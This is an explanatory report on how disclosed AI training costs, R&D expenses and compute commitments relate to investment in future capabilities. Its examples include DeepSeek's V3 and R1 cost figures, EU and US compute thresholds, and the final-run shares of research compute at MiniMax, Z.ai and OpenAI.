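# How well disclosed AI training spending measures investment in future capabilities

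## What published AI spending figures measure

AI developers, their cloud suppliers and journalists publish many figures for AI spending, such as what a model cost to train, what a company spent on research in a year and how much it will pay for data centres. Forecasters treat these figures as a sign of capability investment, which is spending in a given period intended to make later models more capable. The money may pay for compute (the work that AI chips do, measured in operations, chip-hours or dollars), data or staff. Standard company accounts classify spending by how the company acquired a resource and which part of the business used it, so they have no line for capability investment.

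### From a chip to an expense

How a company accounts for spending on compute depends on whether it buys chips or rents them. If it buys them, the spending is capital expenditure, as it would be for buildings and other long-lived assets. The company spreads the cost over the chips' assumed useful life as depreciation, so each year's income statement shows only part of it. If the assumed life is five years, a dollar spent on chips becomes an expense of 20 cents a year. If the company rents the same chips from a cloud provider, it normally records the rent as an expense as it uses them.

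Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rents much of its computing capacity. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists among the company's costs cloud fees paid to Amazon and Google, rented data-centre space, equipment leases and energy bills. Rented chips are capital expenditure for their owners, so adding a developer's compute bill to those owners' capital expenditure counts some hardware twice.

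How a company uses its chips determines where it records the expense. Research compute is all the compute used to develop models, including experiments, synthetic training data, models that the company abandons, and final training runs. A final training run produces a released model and includes its later tuning. Companies normally record all these costs as research and development expense. Running a finished model is called inference, and how a company records its cost depends on who is using the model. The cost of serving paying customers belongs in cost of revenue. The cost of serving free users may count as sales and marketing, since it helps to win customers. Anthropic records the compute its own staff use to run its models as research and development, along with training, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

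Only some inference spending is investment in future capabilities. When a model writes training examples for its successor, the cost of that inference is an investment in capability. When an employee asks the same model to tidy a slide deck, the chips do much the same work, but no later model benefits. Both costs could end up in the same expense line. Accounting rules also lead some developers to capitalise part of their development costs, recording an intangible asset and amortising it over later years, while others expense these costs immediately.

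### The figures usually quoted

The cost of a final training run is the narrowest figure in circulation, and it is usually an estimate. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, start from the number of operations in the run (FLOP, short for floating-point operations) and convert it to dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

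Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that the run achieves. The formula excludes salaries, failed runs and experiments.

Research and development expense covers much more, including staff. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the full development cost of four models (GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra) and attributed 29–49% of it to research staff. The range fell to 19–33% when share awards were excluded. A company whose shares gain value may therefore report a larger research expense for the same staff and chips.

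The total compute bill includes all computing costs, so it rises when customers send more queries as well as when researchers run more experiments. It excludes salaries.

Capital expenditure is the largest annual figure and the least direct measure of any one developer's research. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the expected 2026 total for the hyperscalers, the companies that run the biggest clouds, at nearly $700 billion. Some of that pays for data-centre leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems. Epoch AI judges that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers. Google and Meta each own a frontier laboratory but also use AI chips for much else, and outsiders cannot see how they divide the hardware. Epoch AI (2026) could only place Google DeepMind's compute in late 2025 between about 1 million and 2.5 million H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia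 H100 chips that would have the same total rated speed.

Purchase commitments are contracts to buy future computing capacity, and they become expenses only as suppliers deliver it. Daily Sabah reports that Anthropic has committed more than $500 billion to six partners over a decade. A New York Times tally in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reaches $807 billion by including agreements whose final cost depends on conditions such as how much capacity arrives. Anthropic has to book much of this capacity years ahead, before it knows how much its customers will use, so the split between research and serving customers is still undecided.

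### Four tests

Four tests show how far a published figure departs from capability investment.

- Coverage: is all the investment in the figure? OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and Denain and Wu put the final runs of its released models at only about $500 million of that. A final-run figure would have missed nine-tenths of the research compute and every salary.

- Purity: is anything else in it? Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion, of which $2.38 billion went on serving paying customers, according to Tom's Hardware. Free access to Claude took up to another $640 million by the outlet's estimate.

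- Timing: does the figure fall in the period when the work was done? The hardware that trained GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, while Cottier and colleagues put the final run's share of that cost, with energy, at $40 million. Capital expenditure would show the whole $800 million at purchase and nothing in the later years when the chips were still working.

- Price against quantity: did the company buy more compute, or pay more for it? Denain and Wu assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. At the lower price $300 million buys 200 million chip-hours, and at the higher price it buys 100 million.

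A spending figure can understate the level of investment and still track its growth accurately. If final training runs always took 10% of research compute, their cost would be far below total investment but would grow at the same rate. If their share rose from 10% to 20% while the total stayed flat, their cost would double even though investment had not grown. Most forecasters want the growth rate, so a figure that captures a small but constant share of investment misleads them less than one that captures a larger but changing share.

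### Why forecasters use spending

Many forecasts of AI progress extrapolate the inputs to AI development. According to *AI in 2030*, a 2025 Epoch AI report commissioned by Google DeepMind, compute has driven much of the improvement in models, training compute has grown 4–5x a year since 2010, and once scaling starts to improve performance on a task, further improvement tends to be predictable. Projecting compute to 2030 therefore gives at least a minimum estimate of what models will be able to do. The report says capabilities could improve faster than this if compute is not the bottleneck, and it treats investment as the largest uncertainty in the compute trend.

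Money matters to these forecasts partly because developers may run short of it. Sustaining recent growth in compute takes exponentially more capital, and the largest developers now plan projects that cost far more than their profits, as Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) points out. Spending is also easier to track than compute, because developers rarely disclose how many operations they run or for what purpose, while dollar figures appear in tax filings, prospectuses and leaks to the press.

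METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) is a current example of a model that takes compute as an input. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In its model, software efficiency S improves at the rate

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

where L is human labour, C is compute and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Compute also enters by another route, since f rises with the product of C and S. The model does not predict C. It takes a ready-made series in which compute grows 2.6x a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards, and on that basis its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development falls in 2032. The simulations draw the exponents from ranges but use a single path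 for compute, so the spread of dates leaves out any doubt about that path.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which METR's note simplifies, also takes compute growth as an input. The project sees a significant chance that limits on investment, chip production or energy will soon slow the growth of inputs.

A forecast by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, starts from dollars. They pieced together OpenAI's spending on research compute from 2018 to 2025, using its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, and converted it to operations. They then compared it with METR's time horizon, a measure of how long a software task AI agents can complete with 50% reliability, where length means the time a person would need. Both series had grown at a roughly constant exponential rate. If algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute,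 it follows that

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

One forecast of when AI will be able to complete month-long tasks bases future compute on OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, as reported in the press. Projected spending growth slows from about 2028, which delays the forecast date from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The forecast assumes that more research labour, human or artificial, cannot speed up algorithmic progress without more compute. This assumption is contestable, and if it is wrong, the delay should be shorter.

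If the historical series overstated compute growth by a quarter, perhaps because the later years included some inference costs, the ratio in brackets in the formula would be a fifth too low. Every later growth rate that the model derives from a correct compute forecast would then be a fifth too low as well. Whitfill and colleagues exclude inference from their series for this sort of reason, though they had to assume that inference costs were zero in 2018 and 2022.

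They also say that converting dollars to operations involves guesswork about chips, utilisation and prices. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% utilisation for most training on Nvidia's H800 chip. Across their utilisation and price ranges, a dollar buys between about 1.8 × 10^17 and 8.3 × 10^17 operations, nearly a fivefold difference. An error of that size affects a growth rate only if it changes over the period, for example because prices or utilisation change.

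### How fast the cost of final runs has grown

The standard historical estimate comes from Cottier and colleagues, who studied 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release. They calculated the cost of a training run as the value its hardware lost during the run, plus energy. Chips lose value as better ones appear, and they put that loss at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, so a one-year-old chip keeps about 72% of its price. A 100-day run uses up roughly 9% of the hardware's initial value under their formula, which is why GPT-4's run cost so much less than its cluster.

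By this method, the cost of final runs at the frontier had grown 2.4x a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0x to 2.9x. GPT-4 was the most expensive publicly announced model, at $40 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra had cost $30 million. Pricing the same kind of runs at public cloud rates gave costs about twice as high on average but almost the same growth, 2.5x a year. The growth rate therefore depends less on the pricing method than the cost of any single model does. The paper's extrapolation of this growth put the cost of the largest run at about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already claimed that developers would spend close to that on a single run in 2024.

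Costs seem to have stayed on the trend or moved above it. *AI in 2030* put growth at 2.5x a year and described the amortised compute cost of a frontier model as reaching hundreds of millions of dollars; the 2024 trend line implied roughly $360 million by then. The November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts growth at 3.5x a year. Starting from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, growth of 2.4x a year would give about $1.1 billion at the start of 2027, and growth of 3.5x about $4.7 billion. Some of the gap may reflect the choice of models rather than a real acceleration, since the training-compute trend on the same Epoch AI page covers only language models and begins in 2020, while the 2024 study included other kinds of system and went back further.

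The newer figures help separate changes in price from changes in quantity. Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown 5x a year and that chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49x a year since 2023. Multiplying the 3.5x annual growth in spending by 1.49 gives 5.2x, which is close to the growth in compute, although the rates cover different periods. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for a little over three-quarters of the growth in training compute, and cheaper computation accounts for most of the rest.

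Companies' total compute spending has also grown quickly. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, growing about 4x a year, compared with 3x at OpenAI. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so they are not a direct continuation of the 2024 series.

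Estimates of the compute used outside the final training run have changed more than estimates of how fast final runs grow. In 2024 Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model, including experiments and failed attempts, took 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run. Epoch AI's later figures for OpenAI imply a multiple of about ten. The two estimates are not strictly comparable, because Epoch's covers a whole company for a year, including basic research and unreleased models, while the 2024 range covers the development of a single model. A forecaster who wants a developer's total investment needs the company-wide multiple, which the best available study of training costs in 2024 did not provide.

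## DeepSeek's $5.6 million and what a stated training cost covers

In December 2024 DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, released a language model called V3 and put its training cost at $5.576 million. The figure appears accurate for what it covers. DeepSeek said the figure excluded research, but many readers took it for the full cost of building a leading model.

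### How DeepSeek calculated the figure

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with US export rules. In the main stage, pre-training, the model learned to predict text from 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, or 3.7 days on the whole cluster, for a total of 2.664 million chip-hours. DeepSeek used another 119,000 chip-hours to extend the length of text V3 can handle and 5,000 for post-training, which adapts a model to users' requests. It then multiplied the total of 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

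DeepSeek's reported chip-hours look right. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the values adjusted during training, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so pre-training needed roughly 3.3 × 10^24 operations. To finish in 2.664 million chip-hours, the H800s had to run at about 35% of their rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic. That is plausible, especially as DeepSeek did much of the work in a faster 8-bit format. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas for model size and data to estimate 2.5 million chip-hours, about 10% below DeepSeek's total.

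### What the figure leaves out

DeepSeek noted in the report that the cost covers only the official training of V3, not earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. That research included developing multi-head latent attention, a way of compressing the model's working memory that DeepSeek had already used in V3's predecessor. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that this development took a team several months.

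V3's stated training cost of $5.6 million also excludes salaries. Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek had about 150 employees and relayed claims that it offered promising candidates more than $1.3 million. Five salaries of that size would exceed the stated training cost.

During post-training, DeepSeek also used distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, to give V3 reasoning skills from its R1 series. The V3 calculation does not list the cost of training the R1-series model that V3 learned from.

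The effect of this kind of omission varies by developer. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that IBM put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million. Data processing took $4 million, searches for good training settings $2 million, the final pre-training run $2 million, and post-training with its experiments another $2 million. Under DeepSeek's definition, IBM would have stated between $2 million and $4 million. Writer, a company that sells models to businesses, gave a total of $7–8 million, with $6 million for compute and about $1.5 million for research and development. Wan and colleagues interpret this as 80% of the total going to the final run, compared with 20% at IBM.

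The stated cost of IBM's model, which has 8 billion parameters, is nearly twice that of DeepSeek's, which has 671 billion. Most of that difference could come from what each company chose to include in its figure.

Even post-training figures are hard to compare. The developers of Olmo 3, an open model, tested four learning rates during one post-training stage, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. That test used about 37,000 chip-hours, more than seven times what DeepSeek reported for all of V3's post-training. DeepSeek may have worked more efficiently, or it may have counted only the attempt it kept. *Olmo 3* (2025) cites DeepSeek's $5.576 million as an example of a cost given as a single dollar figure, and instead reports elapsed time as more representative of the resources used. It also gives a cost of $2.75 million, at $2 per chip-hour.

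### A rental price that DeepSeek probably did not pay

DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, according to Patel and colleagues, so it probably didn't rent chips at $2 an hour to train V3. It or High-Flyer had already bought the chips and could not have recovered most of that money by cancelling V3. A notional rent is a reasonable way to charge a project for equipment, and it gives outsiders an idea of what repeating the run would cost, but it doesn't show what DeepSeek paid or when.

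The result also depends on the rental price used, even though DeepSeek's actual spending stays the same. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists April 2026 prices of $2.49 and $2.69 an hour for two kinds of H100 from the cloud company RunPod. At those prices, V3's chip-hours would cost $6.9 million to $7.5 million. At the price used in the scaling-law estimate above, equivalent to about $1.16 an hour, they would cost $3.2 million.

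Counting only the hours of the run affects the stated cost more than the choice of price does. V3 occupied its cluster for about 57 days. Renting those 2,048 chips for a full year at $2 an hour would cost about $36 million, and a developer that owns its chips also pays for the other 308 days, when they would be running experiments, serving users or sitting idle. If the official run used a tenth of the compute that went into V3, roughly the company-wide share that Epoch AI found at OpenAI, the total at DeepSeek's price would be about $56 million before salaries.

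### How investors read it in January 2025

The $5.6 million figure drew wide attention a month after publication, once DeepSeek had released R1, a model that reasons through a problem in writing before it answers. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* reports that investors sold technology shares because they feared cheaper models could threaten the leading AI companies and Nvidia. Nvidia's shares fell nearly 17%, according to a CNBC headline of 27 January cited in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). Patel and colleagues described a prevailing view that DeepSeek's efficiency had made more compute unnecessary and left the industry with far too much capacity.

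A low cost for one final run does not support that conclusion. It shows that a given level of capability had become cheaper to reach, which had been happening for years. Patel and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls fourfold each year. At that rate, matching GPT-4 in December 2024, 21 months after its release, would take about an eleventh of the original compute. Cottier and colleagues put GPT-4's cost at $40 million, or about twice that at cloud prices, so the expected cost of matching it would be $3.5 million to $7 million. V3's $5.6 million falls inside that range, so its cost alone was in line with the trend. DeepSeek still did better than the trend, because V3 was a stronger model than the original GPT-4.

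Developers can also spend the savings on larger models. Patel and colleagues expected this, citing Dario Amodei's argument that more capable models are valuable enough for companies to reinvest whatever they save. A fall in the cost of a training run is therefore weak evidence of whether total investment is rising or falling.

### Outside estimates of DeepSeek's spending

Patel and colleagues published the best-known alternative to the $5.6 million figure on 31 January 2025. They believed that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. They put the capital cost of its servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. They were confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware during its history.

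These numbers are much less certain than V3's chip-hours. The detail behind the chip count is in SemiAnalysis' Accelerator Model, a commercial product, so outsiders cannot easily check it. DeepSeek shares the chips with High-Flyer, which uses some for trading, and still had many H20s, a weaker Hopper chip, on order. The $944 million has no stated period. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek Debates* quotes the same analysis with a different capital cost, $1.3 billion, which suggests that SemiAnalysis revised the figure.

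None of these figures is a yearly budget either. If the servers last five years, $1.6 billion is $320 million a year, and the more cautious $500 million is $100 million a year. Those yearly amounts are 57 and 18 times V3's stated cost. They cover trading and serving customers as well as research, while the $5.6 million leaves out some of the investment in future models. DeepSeek's actual investment probably fell somewhere in the wide range between them.

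One argument in the analysis has since weakened. DeepSeek's first paper on R1 gave no compute figure, and Patel and colleagues thought the company left it out to avoid revealing that it had more chips than people supposed. DeepSeek later published the figure, which was small.

### The $294,000 for R1

A revised version of the R1 paper, published in *Nature* in September 2025, gave a training cost of $294,000. DeepSeek again calculated the cost at $2 per chip-hour (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). It trained R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner, on 512 H800s for about 198 hours. R1 took about 80 hours on the same chips, and creating data for fine-tuning took 5,000 chip-hours.

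| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: longer context | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Fine-tuning data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

DeepSeek built R1 on V3-Base, the version of V3 that had only been pre-trained, and the $294,000 for R1 excludes the cost of training that model. Including V3 brings the total to $5.87 million, of which the work specific to R1 makes up 5%. DeepSeek also mentions preparatory experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 chips, but doesn't report the hours they took.

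Most press coverage noticed that the $294,000 figure for training R1 left out the cost of its base model, V3. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* added about $6 million for V3 and still judged the total far below the tens of millions that people believe rival models cost. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* found estimates for V3 ranging from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. The estimates probably differ more because of what each source includes than because of disagreement about the training run.

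ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* also mentioned the base model, yet it concluded that R1 appeared to have "completely shot down" Amodei's 2024 projection that building a model could eventually cost $100 billion or more. The two numbers do not conflict, because Amodei was projecting the full cost of future frontier models, while DeepSeek's figure covered only the last stage of one existing model.

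*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments deciding whether to develop their own model, also gives the V3 figure without its caveats, listing $5.576 million in a column headed "Cost (USD)". A government that set its budget from that figure could pay for the final training run but not for the team or the experiments.

### What DeepSeek disclosed in 2026

DeepSeek published preview versions of V4, its next generation of models, in April 2026. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*, citing the technical paper, reports that the larger model, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active for any one token, and that DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per active parameter per token, that training took 9.7 × 10^24 operations, about three times as many as V3's pre-training. It would cost about $16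 million on V3's hardware, at V3's efficiency and $2 per GPU-hour. This estimate is rough because DeepSeek's chips and methods have changed since V3.

If DeepSeek stated V4's cost the way it stated V3's, the figure would leave out even more. DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialist models, for areas such as mathematics and coding, and then trained V4 to learn from them. DeepSeek could count the specialists as part of V4's cost or as earlier research, and the total would depend on that choice.

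The low cost of running DeepSeek's models is weak evidence of how much the company spends on research. V4-Flash, the smaller model, was more than 100 times cheaper to run on benchmark tests than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to a research firm cited in AsiaOne's *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models* (2026). The same article cites sources who said that DeepSeek was preparing for a possible stock-market listing. A prospectus with audited accounts would show total research expense, which DeepSeek's technical reports have not provided for V3 or R1.

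### What the law counts

A company can define training cost as it likes, but regulators need a definition that applies to everyone. The European Union's AI Act measures training in computing operations rather than money. It presumes that a general-purpose model is as capable as the most advanced ones if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and requires the provider to assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how providers should count these operations.

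As a general rule, the European Commission wants developers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer starts from an existing model's weights, it must add the compute used to train that model. It must also count the compute used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including samples it discards. If it generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100.

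The exclusions are also broad. A provider need not count compute used for safety tests and other evaluations, for generating publicly accessible synthetic data, or for training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning. It can also leave out compute used to train a model from which the new one is distilled, and compute that helps only through "lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research into better training methods and failed experiments with synthetic data.

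| Activity | Does the Commission count it? | Is it in DeepSeek's figures? |
|---|---|---|
| Official training and tuning of the model | Yes | Yes |
| Training of the model it starts from | Yes | Not in R1's $294,000 |
| Generating private synthetic data | Yes, with discarded samples | 5,000 hours in R1's figure |
| Training of a teacher model for distillation | No | Not in V3's $5.576 million |
| Exploratory research | No | No |

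The two methods differ most on R1. The Commission's method includes V3-Base in R1's total, which therefore starts at about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, whereas DeepSeek's dollar figure for R1 leaves V3-Base out. For a forecaster, the bigger problem is that both methods exclude exploratory research. The Commission has little reason to count failed experiments, since it wants to know how capable a model may be, but they are part of what a developer invests in its next model.

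Providers can estimate operations from chip-hours and utilisation or from the model's design. The Commission accepts any method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%, and it counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally. V3 used a third of the threshold of 10^25 operations. V4-Pro's pre-training is within 3% of the threshold by the rough estimate above, which ignores post-training and synthetic data. The guidelines exclude teacher models but include the output of models that generate private training data, so whether V4-Pro exceeds the threshold could depend on how DeepSeek classifies its specialist models.

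The public does not see the result. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, and the notice must contain the estimate and the method behind it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Other providers must document their computing resources and give the documents to the EU's AI Office on request, though many open-source developers below the threshold are exempt. The Commission does not disclose confidential business information. The only information about training that the act requires providers to publish is a summary of the content they used, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement of the act on them and has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

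American state laws set a higher threshold. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning. V3 used about a thirtieth of that amount. The law's heaviest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

New York nearly wrote a training-cost threshold into law. The RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 required both 10^26 operations and a compute cost of more than $100 million, with the final training run valued at average published cloud prices, which is essentially DeepSeek's method. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would align it with California's law, including its thresholds for operations and revenue. The dollar threshold in both laws is now based on a company's revenue, and neither law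 requires a developer to total its research spending.

### How many developers disclose their compute

Voluntary disclosure is rare. For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, academics score companies each year on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they make public. Of the 13 developers Wan and colleagues assessed in the latest edition, from December 2025, only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute used for the final training run, the compute including research and development, or the cost of the model.

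DeepSeek came third on compute, with 44% of the available points against an average of 26%. It earned points for disclosing the length of the final run, the hardware, the compute provider and how it divides compute among its teams. It earned none for model cost, despite its well-known $5.6 million figure, because Wan and colleagues had chosen R1 as its flagship. DeepSeek had not yet published a training cost for R1 when they first scored it in July and August 2025.

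Average scores on compute rose from 17% in October 2023 to 51% in May 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, before falling to 26%. Some of the fall comes from changes to the index. Wan and colleagues rewrote much of it, and the compute questions now separate the final training run more clearly from development. They also added four companies, but this explains little of the fall, since the nine companies that remained from 2024 average only about 30%. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30% in a year, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

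At least one developer, the Israeli company AI21 Labs, did withdraw information. It disclosed in 2024 that training its model had taken 6 × 10^23 operations, but gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic scored zero on compute in 2025, and Google scored 11%. Wan and colleagues found that developers were least open about the models that probably used the most compute, so the few complete cost breakdowns come from developers whose spending matters least for forecasting the frontier.

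## The final training run's share of research compute at MiniMax, Z.ai and OpenAI

Final training runs took less than a quarter of research compute at MiniMax, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and OpenAI. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose costs that companies can leave out of technical reports, including how much they had spent on research compute. Both publish most of their models, so outsiders can also estimate what the final training runs cost. Denain and Wu compared the two amounts for each company and set the results beside an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI.

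### Matching spending to models

MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute between October 2024 and September 2025. Z.ai spent $216 million between July 2024 and June 2025, at an exchange rate of 7.2 yuan to the dollar. MiniMax rented all its research compute, so its figure should be complete. Z.ai's figure covers only fees to outside suppliers, not hardware the company owned. Z.ai seems to have relied mainly on those suppliers, so the omission is probably small, but it overstates the final runs' share.

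Developers usually release a model some months after paying to train it, so Denain and Wu compared each year of spending with the models released in the 12 months starting one quarter after that year began. For MiniMax, these were the models released in 2025, and for Z.ai, those released from October 2024 to September 2025.

The lag between training and release matters most when one model dominates the total. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 between May and September 2024 and released it in February 2025. If Epoch AI had counted only models released by December 2024, OpenAI's research spending for that year would have included the cost of GPT-4.5, but the total for its final training runs would not.

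For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu converted Epoch AI's estimates of the operations in each final run to dollars. For example, a hypothetical run of 3 × 10^24 operations might use H800 chips, which are each rated at 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 25% utilisation, each chip performs about 8.9 × 10^17 operations an hour, so the run needs 3.37 million chip-hours and costs $7.6 million at $2.25 per chip-hour. The same run costs $3.6 million at 35% utilisation and $1.50 per chip-hour, or $16.9 million at 15% and $3.00. Where a company released both a base model and a tuned version, Denain and Wu counted the base model's training once.

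To turn these ranges into an uncertainty interval, they ran 50,000 simulations, each with random values for utilisation, price and any poorly documented operation counts. Within each simulation, they applied one price and one utilisation rate to every model, reasoning that both depend mostly on market conditions at the time. Errors in price and utilisation therefore don't cancel out when the estimates for the models are added up. These two inputs alone imply a 90% interval from about half to twice the central estimate.

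The study is inconsistent about the utilisation it assumes for reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks. The main text gives a range of 5–20% and the appendix gives 1–10%. The middle of the appendix range is about a third of the middle of the main-text range, so using the appendix range would make that stage roughly three times as expensive.

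### The shares and the models behind them

| Developer | Spending period | Research compute | Final runs | Final runs' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $480 million | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | $27 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | $32 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video-generation model. MiniMax has disclosed too little to determine the model's training compute precisely, and Denain and Wu estimate that training it cost between $5 million and $51 million, with a median of $18 million. They consider this estimate reasonable because the Hailuo models brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue. Without the Hailuo models, the final runs' share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%, which would be about the same as Z.ai's share.

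Denain and Wu point out that that adjustment goes too far, because it removes Hailuo's final runs but leaves its experiments in the research total. If video used a third of research compute, matching its share of revenue, final runs for the other models would be about 18% of the remaining research compute.

OpenAI's share depends just as heavily on the cost of GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated that cost by assuming that 40,000 to 100,000 H100s ran for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $390 million, or four-fifths of the total for OpenAI's final runs. The run would have cost $130 million if every input were at the low end and nearly $1.2 billion if every input were at the high end.

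The $5 billion in research compute is also an estimate. According to press reports, OpenAI told investors in September 2024 that it would spend $3 billion that year on training compute, and it listed another $1 billion as research compute amortised over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full cost of the amortised compute $2 billion and the total $5 billion. If the period were four years, the full cost would be $4 billion, the total $7 billion and the final runs' share about 7%. If the $1 billion was the whole cost, the share would be 12%. In all three cases, most of the money went to experiments and other research.

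These are shares of spending. Shares of operations would differ because experiments waste more chip time than final runs do: jobs fail, researchers stop to debug them and chips sit idle between runs. Suppose final runs account for 10% of spending and operate at 30% utilisation, while all other research operates at 15%. Final runs would then perform 18% of the operations. In this example, a forecaster who estimated total research compute by dividing the final runs' operations by 10% would overstate it by about 80%.

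Denain and Wu also considered whether companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments. These companies can read published research, hire people who know what worked elsewhere, or train on the output of stronger models, so final runs should take a larger share of their research compute. MiniMax, which Anthropic has accused of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, fits this prediction, but the uncertainty over Hailuo weakens that evidence. Z.ai does not clearly fit, and Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to settle the question.

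Companies that learn from others still have to experiment. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that a follower must find out which reported methods work, build its own reinforcement learning environments and do a new training run, which takes perhaps three months. MiniMax and Z.ai together spent less than a tenth as much on compute as Anthropic in 2025, yet most of their research compute went to work other than final training runs.

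### The companies' 2026 results

Both companies have since reported on the first half of 2026, but neither report separates compute from other research and development expense, so the final runs' share can't be updated directly. Payroll figures do give a minimum for what each company spent on everything except staff.

MiniMax's research expense rose from $124.3 million in the first half of 2025 to $296.9 million a year later. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) attributes the increase mainly to cloud services for training. The company's entire payroll, including share awards, was $68.9 million. Even if every employee worked in research, at least $228 million of the research expense went to other things, presumably mostly compute. That is well above the $141 million MiniMax spent on research compute in the full year that Denain and Wu studied.

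MiniMax's future accounts may be harder to interpret. Its property, plant and equipment grew from $1.6 million to $74.9 million in six months, while depreciation on those assets was only $2.3 million. If the new assets are mostly servers, MiniMax no longer rents all its compute, and the cost of those servers will appear in its income statement as depreciation over several years.

MiniMax's losses are a worse guide to its research than its expenses are. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) shows the annual loss quadrupling from $465 million to $1.87 billion. Excluding share awards, listing costs and changes in the value of financial liabilities, the loss rose only from $244 million to $251 million.

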